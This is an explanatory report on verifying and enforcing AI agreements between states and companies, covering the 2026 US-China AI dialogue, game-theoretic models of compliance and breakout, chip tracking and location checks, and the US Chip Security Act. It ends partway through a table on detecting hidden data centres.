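# Verifying and enforcing AI agreements between states and between companies

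## What do AI agreements promise, and what does it take to check and enforce them?

An AI agreement is a set of promises between states, or between companies, about how they will develop, use or share artificial intelligence. The promises range from holding talks to not training systems above a certain size. The states or companies that make them are the parties to the agreement. Verification is any process that gives one party evidence about whether another is complying. Enforcement is what the parties do to prevent violations or to penalize those they find.

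Verification and enforcement are familiar from arms control, where states have counted one another's missiles for decades. Agreements about advanced AI are much newer. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed on a regular dialogue and an incident channel, and several American technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Researchers have worked out how to check far more demanding agreements, and there is a draft treaty on superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability). Much of the writing on verification is therefore about agreements that nobody has made yet.

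### From rule to response

An enforceable agreement needs a rule, a declaration, a check, a judgement and a response, in that order. For example, suppose two states each promise to tell the other before training an AI model above a certain size.

The rule has to fix "size" in a way that both sides can measure. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, and the total number of operations in a training run measures how large the run is. The amount of computing above which an agreement's rules apply is its compute threshold; say that the two states set theirs at 10²⁶ FLOP. Training on that scale takes place on AI chips, which are processors specialised for training and running AI models, and the total follows from a multiplication:

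total FLOP = number of chips × top speed of each chip (FLOP per second) × share of that speed achieved × seconds

If each chip has a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and achieves 40% of it, 100,000 chips reach the threshold in about 29 days and 10,000 chips in about 290. (The speed is a round figure close to that of Nvidia's H100. Computing capacity can be measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one H100.) A promise about models can therefore be checked by counting chips and the time they run, which an outsider has some hope of doing.

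Each state then declares its data centres, the chips in them, and the large training runs it plans. Declared use is computing that a party has reported under the agreement, and undeclared use is computing that it has not. Verifiers must check whether the chips in declared data centres did what the owner reported, and whether the state has other chips that it did not declare. No state can hand over a document proving that it has no hidden data centre.

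*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford report, distinguishes two roles in verifying an agreement. The Prover tries to show credibly that it is following the agreement. The Verifier examines all the information it can get and draws its own conclusion. In a mutual deal, each state has both roles. A Verifier can also work without the Prover's help, using satellite images or intelligence operations, which Harack and colleagues call unilateral verification.

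Someone must then decide, to some standard of proof, whether the evidence shows a violation. An unexpected rise in a data centre's power consumption, for example, might come from a secret training run or from a week of heavy chatbot use. Each party could make this decision for itself, or it could fall to a joint commission or an independent body. A response makes sense only after that decision. The other party might then demand an explanation, suspend its own obligations, or impose sanctions.

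Not every link has to be written into the agreement. A state can monitor by satellite and retaliate through trade without a clause that permits it, so breaking a deal with no written penalty may still have consequences. Measures outside the agreement can't as easily make up for a vague rule. If the two states in the example had promised only to be "responsible" about large models, satellite images could not show a breach.

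### Five families of agreement

Harack and colleagues sort the agreements that states might make about AI into five families. One state can transfer useful knowledge about AI to another, for example about its risks, or transfer resources such as chips. States can also pool resources toward a common goal, prepare together to detect and respond to AI emergencies, or regulate AI development and deployment according to shared rules, as in the invented example. For each family, they rate one or two sample agreements twice, once as things stood when the report was published in July 2025 and once assuming five years of serious effort.

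| Family | Sample agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Transfer resources | Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources | Pool resources toward an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detect and respond to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
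| Regulate | Regulate computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Transfers face political limits because a state that sends chips or know-how abroad has to decide whether it can accept the risk that the recipient will use them against it. According to the report, better tools would probably reduce that risk only at the margin. Pooling does best because a joint institution ordinarily gives its members enough information to see that nobody is misusing the pooled resources. Most such institutions have dealt with fairly low-stakes matters, though the report cites the European Coal and Steel Community as one that affected core state interests.

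Emergencies and data-centre rules both score badly in 2025 because a party has to prove something about computations. Satellites can reveal a data centre and its power supply, but they can't reliably show what the chips inside are calculating, so the Verifier depends on the Prover's cooperation. Harack and colleagues build that cooperation around chips because chips are physical objects, which makes them easier to control than data or algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI. In one of their schemes, the parties would install narrow-purpose verification hardware in existing data centres and build a further data centre, verified by both sides, where they could run checks on confidential material without exposing it.

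Agreements on AI weapons are harder to verify. Mobile AI-enabled devices used for sensitive purposes present technical obstacles, and armed forces are unwilling to give up secrecy about them. Even five years of work raises the rating only from "very limited" to "limited".

The table records expert judgement, which the report describes as approximate, rather than the results of trials. According to a note in the report, its 27 authors do not necessarily agree with every claim. The five-year estimate assumes that someone makes a serious effort, so it is not a forecast that data-centre rules will be verifiable by 2030.

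### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and Chinese governments held no official dialogue on AI for more than two years after a meeting in May 2024, as Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University, points out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a new one during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first session took place as part of trade talks in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce's official explanation of those talks, *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果*, names Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as the two leads and places the dialogue under the existing trade consultations.

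Each government published its own text at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington that week. The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's text is a list of eight points of consensus, published by Xinhua as *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), and the seventh point concerns AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the English wording of both. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". In both texts, the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits. Both also provide for "a bilateral communication channel", for "SI incidents" in the American text and "AI incidents" in the Chinese. The next exchange was due "by" November 2026 in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese.

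The two governments use different names but are probably talking about the same technology. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, while the Trump administration applies it to AI in general. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because "it means it's fake", as he told reporters in remarks carried by CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. China's Foreign Ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, and the Chinese texts kept using the ordinary term. Neither government's text defines an incident, which is a more serious problem than the difference in names.

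The dialogue includes no checks or penalties. Attendance hardly needs checking, since both parties are in the room and know whether the meeting took place. Neither text covers whether what the parties tell each other there is true or complete.

The incident channel also has no check or penalty, and the omission matters more here. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports Bessent's view that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. It adds that public statements do not settle who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The published wording describes an ability to warn, not an obligation, so a government that kept a serious incident to itself would break no clear rule, and the other government would have no agreed way of finding out. It is also uncertain whether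 the channel was working by the autumn. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that Bessent did not say whether it was in operation when he set out his plans on 10 November.

In the same speech, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of the technology, according to Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). Such an exchange would inform both sides without committing either to run a particular test or to hold back a model that failed one.

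Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and always keep it under human control, according to the Xinhua account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese readout also recorded a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, but no major breakthrough. A pledge in those terms contains no commitment that a Verifier could check.

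The most specific claim to come out of Shenzhen concerns military AI, and it rests on what Bessent told CNBC the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the understanding in two ways: that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that "no major military operation" should begin without human involvement. The second version would leave many smaller decisions to machines. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement after the talks included the understanding, and neither government has explained how it will work in practice, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. It therefore has no means of verification, no penalty and no public wording that both sides have endorsed.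 It also belongs to the category that Harack and colleagues found hardest to verify, so writing it down would solve only part of the problem.

Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes this as a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China, and notes that nobody had given details of the guardrails' content, their timing or how they would apply to the two countries. Until someone does, the guardrails include no check and no penalty. CBS News reported that Trump had told reporters in September that the United States was leading and that he was "not looking to open it up". China could not check the guardrails unless the United States opened up at least a little.

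UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that another session of the dialogue was due on 27 November and that officials were still working out the agenda and the list of participants. The article does not show that the session took place or that it decided anything.

### Why most published schemes assume stricter deals

In terms of the Oxford families, the September dialogue is a modest transfer of knowledge about risks. The incident channel is a first step in emergency preparation, but it includes no shared way to detect an emergency. Nothing in the published passages on AI limits training, counts chips or sets a compute threshold. Most published verification schemes are designed around such limits, so they currently have no rule to check.

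Harack and colleagues are open about having chosen the hard case. They make four pessimistic assumptions, and the invented 10²⁶ FLOP threshold helps to show what each one costs the Verifier:

- Developers can train a large model across many scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency. Ten sites with 10,000 chips each then do the work of one site with 100,000, and the Verifier has to cover small sites as well as large ones.
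- Algorithms may improve quickly, so that a given amount of computing yields a much more capable model. A threshold that catches every dangerous system in one year may miss some in the next.
- Armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, some of it on the very chips that the Verifier wants to examine.
- Future treaties may have to govern even that secret work in detail, so the checks must reveal whether a party complies and almost nothing else.

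The last two raise what the report calls the transparency-security trade-off, meaning that the openness that proves compliance may also make a state less secure. The special hardware and the jointly verified data centre are mainly meant to address this. A treaty that exempted military computing would need them less, but the exemption would be large and a violator could use it.

There are good reasons to design for the worst case. A method that works under all four assumptions should also work in easier conditions, but not vice versa. Verification hardware takes years to develop and install, so governments that wait for a treaty before starting would be unable to check compliance with it. Sometimes a deal also becomes politically realistic only once there is a way to verify it. The report gives the example of the late Cold War, when new ways of verifying missiles widened the range of politically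 realistic deals and eventually helped make possible the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987.

This approach is less useful for the agreements that governments are actually making. To check the incident channel, a Verifier would need to know whether officials or companies on the other side had learned of a serious incident and kept quiet, and a count of chip operations would seldom show that. The "no" for data-centre regulation in 2025 also applies to a demanding version of the task. Two governments that wanted a rule only for the largest civilian data centres, and could tolerate some uncertainty about the rest, would face an easier problem than the one the report addresses.

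## When does checking make a deal worth keeping?

How much uncertainty a government can tolerate depends on what the other side would gain by cheating and what it would lose if caught. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes this precise. A simple model is a repeated game, in which two parties decide in each period, such as the months between two rounds of inspections, whether to comply or cheat.

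While both comply, each receives a payoff c per period. A party that cheats while the other complies receives g in that period. If the deal breaks down, each receives r per period from then on, which is the value of an unrestrained race. The payoffs rank g > c > r, so cheating pays best for the moment, but both parties prefer the deal to the race. The model needs three more quantities:

- d, the discount factor, is the weight a party gives to a payoff one period away. At d = 0.9, next period's payoff counts for 90% of the same payoff today. A government that expects to lose office soon has a low d.
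- p, the detection probability, is the chance that the other party notices cheating in the period when it happens.
- F is a one-off penalty, such as sanctions, that the cheater pays when the deal breaks down, one period after detection.

Cheating once brings an immediate gain of g − c. With probability p the other party notices, the deal ends, and the cheater receives r instead of c in every later period. A loss of c − r that recurs forever is worth (c − r) × (1 + d + d² + …), which equals (c − r)/(1 − d). The penalty F comes on top. All of this starts one period later, so the party multiplies it by d. Complying is at least as good as cheating if:

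g − c ≤ d × p × [(c − r)/(1 − d) + F]

The left side is the temptation to cheat, and the right side is the expected loss from being caught. A party that cheats undetected faces the same choice in the next period, so a party with no reason to cheat once has no reason to cheat repeatedly.

For example, if c = 3, g = 5 and r = 1, cheating gains 2 at once, and each period of racing yields 2 less than the deal. The table gives the lowest detection probability that makes compliance worthwhile.

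| Discount factor | F = 0 | F = 4 | F = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.9 | 11% | 9% | 7% |
| d = 0.7 | 43% | 27% | 17% |
| d = 0.5 | 100% | 50% | 29% |

A patient party complies even if the other side would miss eight violations out of nine, because it would lose a lot of future cooperation if caught. With patience at d = 0.5 and no penalty, a party does equally well by cheating or complying, even if every violation is detected. If it is any less patient, inspections alone can't sustain the deal, however good they are. The penalty matters most to the impatient party.

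Faster detection and response also help. Suppose d = 0.5 is the discount factor for one year. If the parties could detect and respond within six months, the six-month discount factor would be about 0.71, and a 41% chance of detection per half-year would be enough without any penalty.

In the model, one detected violation ends the deal for good, a punishment game theorists call a grim trigger. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that the same threat can hold two AI companies to a safe pace in its own model. Both keep their systems level with progress in safety, and both race forever if either stops doing so. But meeting the condition means only that a deal can last. Racing can also sustain itself, because a party that expects its rival to race may do best by racing too.

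### When cheating succeeds before anyone can respond

The condition assumes that discovery returns the cheater to r, the payoff of an ordinary race. That assumption fails if the cheater gains a decisive benefit before the other party can detect the violation and respond, because the cheater then keeps its advantage after discovery. The time a violator needs to gain that benefit after it starts to cheat is called breakout time.

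Suppose a successful breakout leaves the cheater with 4 per period instead of 1. Then c − r becomes 3 − 4 = −1, and with F = 0 the right side of the condition is negative. The cheater is better off once the deal has collapsed, so raising p does not deter it. A penalty could still deter it, but only if the other party remains strong enough to impose one.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a mutual pause in AI development. A leader and a follower six months behind both stop improving their systems. If the follower secretly resumes at the start of the pause, it catches up in 12 months, so the leader has that long to notice and restart. In Gan's illustrative case, the pause is worth 2.5 to each side, a race is worth 1.0 to each, and cheating without a response is worth 3.2 to the cheater. A cheater therefore gains 0.7 if the leader doesn't respond in time and loses 1.5 if detection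 leads to a race, so a 32% chance of detection within the 12 months is enough to deter cheating.

That much monitoring is just enough to deter a follower, and one that tried anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. A government might want better odds. By Gan's formula, cutting the follower's chance of success to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring.

The time available to detect cheating also shrinks. Computing capacity keeps growing during the pause even though the AI systems don't advance, so a follower that starts to cheat after one year needs only 8.6 months to catch up, and after two years only 5.7. The parties then have to pay for monitoring that finds violations faster. In Gan's example, this cost exceeds the benefit of the deal once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. A one-month delay in restarting moves that point up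 to 14.8 months. Halving the cost of monitoring moves it back to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost rules out the deal from the start.

Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and strategic control, so the dates are not forecasts, and the direction of the result is more useful than the exact months. The result also depends on what counts as decisive. In Gan's main scenario, a follower that overtakes the paused leader still does not reach the final milestone first, because it can no longer learn from the leader and its own research is much slower. The breakout benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower can use it against the leader before the leader recovers.

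### Why the same inspections may deter only one party

Each party to a deal has to satisfy the condition with its own numbers, so a treaty that gives both sides the same inspection rights can still constrain one much less than the other. Suppose that both have d = 0.5 and that inspections would catch a violation 60% of the time. One party depends on the other for AI chips and would lose F = 4 if it were cut off. A 50% chance of detection is enough to deter it, so it complies. The other makes its own chips and has little to fear from sanctions, so its F is close to 0 and the same inspections do not deter it.

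A penalty counts only if the other party would impose it, and doing so can hurt that party too. Cutting off chip sales costs the seller money, and restarting an AI race exposes the party that restarts it to its dangers. The F in the condition is therefore the penalty that the potential violator expects, which may be much less than the penalty written into the agreement. Historical evidence is needed to determine whether powerful parties actually break more deals.

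The other terms also vary between parties. A state that expects to do well in an open race has a high r and loses less when the deal collapses. The result can be sensitive to these differences. In Gan's example, if the leader would take 55% of the control at stake in a race instead of half, the follower gains less from the deal, and the last date at which it can hold falls from 18.9 months to 10.8.

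Near equals face a different problem because they have little time to react. If the follower has as much computing capacity as the leader but is six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

### The transparency-security trade-off

Monitoring costs money, but Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle to arms control is that monitoring can also make the inspected state less secure, since inspectors may learn how to attack it.

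The model has one state that might arm and another that might monitor it. If the monitoring state can see enough with its own satellites and spies, the two can make a "closed" deal without inspections. Otherwise they need an "open" deal, in which the first state admits inspectors or hands over information. The first state must be open enough that cheating is likely enough to be detected, but not so open that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal. If no level of openness meets both requirements, no deal is possible. In the compliance condition, inspections raise p for the state that admits them, but they can also raise g for the state that sends them.

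According to Coe and Vaynman, without this trade-off a deal would always be available, however fast a cheater could arm. With perfect monitoring, the other side would detect cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal. It would be no worse off militarily, and both sides would have saved the cost of arming until the cheating began.

This seems to contradict the importance of breakout time, but the two models make different assumptions about monitoring. Coe and Vaynman treat its budgetary cost as negligible and allow detection to approach certainty. In Gan's model, every increase in monitoring adds to the cost, and a shorter breakout time requires more monitoring. However, Gan leaves out the harm that transparency can do to a state's security. An AI agreement would probably have to deal with both the cost of monitoring and the security risks of transparency.

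Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections. The office responsible for concealing the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the palaces where he lived were possible hiding places. The United States was backing attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Inspections thorough enough to satisfy Washington would have endangered the regime, but senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

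Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Warships took years to build, typically in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. Factories for civil aircraft could switch to making bombers, and checking them would have required inspectors. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have exposed how poorly stocked its forces were and so weakened its guarantee to France.

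The trade-off eased during the negotiations that led to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The United States proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. Negotiators later settled on narrower access, including a sensor at a missile factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

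The evidence for the theory is strongest where documents record what officials feared at the time, as they do for Britain and for Saddam's meetings. But Coe and Vaynman chose the cases, and three periods cannot show how often the trade-off prevents a deal. The arms races they studied make up almost 40% of all arming over two centuries, but that figure doesn't show how much of the arming the trade-off caused. The model also leaves out false alarms. Coe and Vaynman accept that frequent ones would make a deal harder to sustain, because a party that may be punished anyway has less reason to comply. The model also includes little about domestic politics, which Vaynman takes up in a later book. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), she argues that uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible.

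By Coe and Vaynman's criteria, a rule about the number of large data centres should be easier to agree on than a rule about what they compute. A very large data centre, like a battleship, is big and takes time to build. The computations inside are closer to the output of an aircraft factory, because satellites can't reliably reveal them and the same building holds other secrets.

### Are AI agreements unstable by nature?

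Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence argue that each state would gain by defecting, whatever the other did. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) replies that losing control of AI would harm the winner too. If that harm is likely or severe enough, a state has selfish reasons to stop racing.

A shared risk lowers g, the payoff from cheating, possibly below c, the payoff from complying. In the payoff table of *Against racing to AGI* (2025), two states that both refrain from racing receive 5 each, while a state that races alone receives 3 and leaves the other with 0. The temptation g − c is then 3 − 5 = −2, so the compliance condition holds even with no chance of detection. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or trust dilemma. Each side wants to comply if the other does, but neither wants to comply alone. Checking is still useful for reassuring each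 side that the other is complying, though it isn't needed to deter cheating.

How large does the risk have to be? Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give a rough test. They set the value of the deal at 1 and count both losing the race and a catastrophe as 0. The deal is stable if:

value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance that the first to cheat wins < 1

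If winning is worth 1.5 and a race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, the deal holds as long as the cheater's chance of winning is below 74%. Quick detection should keep that chance nearer to 50%. But if winning is worth 2, the limit falls to about 56%, which leaves little room for error. By the same inequality, a high enough risk makes cheating pointless whatever the odds of winning. That point is 1 − 1/(value of winning), or one third when winning is worth 1.5. (Aarne and Petrie print it as 1/(value of winning), which does not follow from their own formula.)

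The test has one acknowledged bias in favour of the deal. Most governments would rather lose to a rival than see humanity destroyed, and a state that thinks it could survive defeat has more reason to risk a race.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, which has not been peer reviewed, states are most tempted to race when they are nearly level, and a mutual race is then often the only stable outcome. When they are far apart, the leader may prefer to pause, while the laggard sees a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a moratorium are limited at present, but they expect rising concern about AI to widen them.

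Fudenberg and Koh find that the importance of detection depends on the shared risk of a disaster, which in their model ends both companies' profits. When the risk is low, the companies cannot sustain a safe pace. When it is high enough, racing is unprofitable however long a company can hide its latest system, so the safe pace can hold without detection. Between these levels, the safe pace can hold only if the rival discovers hidden progress soon enough. Verification is most valuable in this middle range, where the danger is serious but a head start is still tempting.

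Very high risk can also undermine the threat to restart the race if someone cheats. In a version of Gan's model in which a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, a leader that discovers a breakout would rather stay paused than restart. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race survivable enough, and at the baseline monitoring cost the deal can then last only until month 10.4. Fudenberg and Koh's high-risk companies avoid this problem because secret racing is not worth it to them, whereas Gan's follower still gains from a breakout if the leader stays paused.

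AI agreements are not inherently unstable, but shared danger alone does not make them stable. Whether a party would cheat depends on how much danger it believes there is. In Aarne and Petrie's test, with winning worth 1.5, a government that puts the risk of catastrophe at 40% would not cheat even if it were sure to win. A government that puts the risk at 10% would cheat if it thought its chance of winning was above 74%. If these two governments sign a deal, the monitoring has to be good enough to deter the less worried one.

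## Can hidden AI chips and data centres be found?

To monitor a limit on computing, a Verifier has to know where the chips are. It must follow new chips from the factory to the data centre where they will run, and find existing chips that nobody declared. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a July study from the Existential Risk Observatory, concludes that tracking new chips is feasible today, but that finding hidden ones becomes impractical once the clusters that matter are small enough. Successful tracking would make the search easier, because if no new chip could reach a hidden site, the parties would need to search only once, when the agreement began.

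### From the factory to the buyer

A finished AI chip combines a processor with stacks of fast memory, and very few companies can make either part or join them together. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that attaches the memory. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the memory. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. Inspectors at a few plants could therefore count nearly all advanced AI chips as they were made.

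Under Koopmanschap and Barten's scheme, the parties record each chip at fabrication, testing, packaging and installation. By default they refuse transfers to places outside the agreement, and they stop production at any plant they can't track. If monitoring failed altogether, they could halt production of new chips. Building a secret factory is not a realistic way around this at present, because frontier chip plants are too large and complex to build covertly.

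This judgement covers only the technology. Koopmanschap and Barten leave aside legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles, and they do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's tracking. The industry's concentration makes counting easy only if the few governments that host it allow the count.

Nvidia sells some AI chips directly to users, some to server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, and some through a few large distributors, which supply many small resellers around the world. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) consider it impractical to trace every sale, and documents can be forged. Most of their proposals instead check whether a chip is where it should be. They wrote for officials who enforce American export controls, but they expect the same methods to be useful for international agreements.

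### Registers, inspections and location checks

These checks work best with a register that lists each chip's serial number, owner and approved site. Seven of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include such a register. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American agency that enforces export controls, has records of what companies have shipped, but those records don't show what is at a site now.

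Before an on-site inspection, the company sends inspectors its inventory and a map of its server racks. The inspectors then read the serial numbers on a random sample of chips and compare them with the register. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as highly effective, though intrusive and expensive. Inspectors can still be deceived. In 2026, American prosecutors accused three men linked to Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle servers to China and of showing inspectors non-working replicas in their place. One allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to confirm who their hosts are and that the equipment runs. For more certainty, inspectors can have a working chip identify itself with a built-in cryptographic key.

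Video inspections cost less. A site can install fixed cameras, or its staff can carry a camera around while an auditor tells them which racks to open. AI can now generate convincing video in real time, so the auditor has to make unpredictable requests, such as asking someone to hold up a code. Avellar and Grunewald rate both forms as moderately effective.

A verifier could also ask owners to send in the chips themselves. In one proposal, the US Bureau of Industry and Security would choose serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. A chip that had been moved to another country would be unlikely to arrive in time. The burden on owners would be small, since data centres already replace faulty chips. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, about 0.45% were replaced each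 year. But these offices would need secure storage and staff who could recognise counterfeits, and a rival state might be less willing than a commercial customer to hand over chips from a sensitive site.

Inspectors can check a chip's approximate location without visiting it. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which signs its reply with its built-in key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the message was sent, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. Replies to several landmarks narrow the area further. This locates the chip only to a region, which may be enough to show that it isn't in a prohibited country.

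The method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. But it works only after the operator has installed the chip and connected it to a network, so it can't detect a chip being diverted in transit. An adversary might also interfere with the timing or take control of a landmark server. Some chips covered by an agreement between states would be in military data centres whose owners will not connect them to anyone else's server, so the parties would need another way to check those chips.

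### How many chips does a Verifier need to check?

Suppose a register lists 100,000 chips and 1,000 of them are missing. A chip picked at random has a 99% chance of being where it should be. The chance that this is true of 300 random chips is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5%. Checking 300 therefore finds at least one gap with about 95% probability. In general:

chance of finding a gap = 1 − (1 − share missing)ⁿ, where n is the number of checks

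Deterrence may require much less. In the earlier example of a party that depends on the other side for its chips, a 50% chance of detection was enough, and 69 checks would provide it.

The chance of finding a gap depends on the share of chips that is missing. If 1,000 chips were missing from a register of 10 million, 300 checks would have a 3% chance of finding a gap, and a 95% chance would take about 30,000 checks. A violator that needs a fixed number of chips is therefore harder to catch in a country that has many chips.

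The calculation also assumes that checking a missing chip always reveals that it is missing. If a replica or a fake video hid this half the time, the chance of finding a missing chip with 300 checks would fall from 95% to 78%.

Checks can also turn up mismatches when nobody has cheated. At an annual replacement rate of 0.45%, the owners of 100,000 chips would replace 450 a year. If nobody updated the register, 300 random checks would find at least one mismatch about 74% of the time. A single mismatch is therefore a reason to ask questions before concluding that anyone cheated. Sampling from the register also can't find chips that were never registered.

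### The US Chip Security Act

The United States may soon make some of these checks compulsory for the chips it exports. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). By November, the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

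On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee approved the Act's inclusion in the final defence bill. Eastland, citing unnamed sources, reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that this was the last approval the Act needed from congressional leaders. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law. In early December, though, Congress had not yet released the final text or voted on it.

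The House committee's version of the Chip Security Act, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to show reliably, as far as is practicable, whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. The department could choose among facility inspections, company attestations and location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

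Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, identifies two weaknesses that would matter for a later treaty. The audits in the committee's version are "periodic", which need not mean random or at short notice, so a company could have time to prepare. The department is allowed, but not required, to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. Without that record, there would be no list of chips to sample from. Eastland's sources said that the bills had changed little in the final negotiations, so both weaknesses may remain.

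The chip industry objected mainly on technical grounds. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Newsroom America notes that the staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

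The company's later actions support Foster. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud providers that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Software on each server sends readings to a service that Nvidia runs. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, the tool can also confirm cryptographically that the components are genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia will add physical inspections after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

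That is strong evidence that tracking is feasible, but it doesn't show that tracking would stop a determined smuggler. Nvidia has not announced a start date for the requirement, its exact method for locating chips, or any penalties for customers that refuse.

The Act would also be a one-sided basis for a treaty. It applies to chips exported from the United States, and the results go to the American government, so China would learn nothing about the chips in American data centres.

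### Chips with no known owner

Sales records give a first estimate of how much computing could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research organisation Epoch AI, which counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as an approximate upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

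The limit may be too high, since a million stray chips are unlikely to end up in one building. It may also be too low, because we can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. A company with a well-documented stock could still keep some of it at an undeclared site. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres, which concentrates on large sites that public sources can confirm, accounts for only 15% of the chips, or about 3 million.

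### What satellites and power records can show

A Verifier can search for hidden data centres by looking for their cooling equipment. All the power a data centre uses turns into heat, which the equipment has to remove, and the equipment changes with the size of the data centre.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it is common | Data centres worldwide above this power |
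|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large buildings | 335 to 1,325 |
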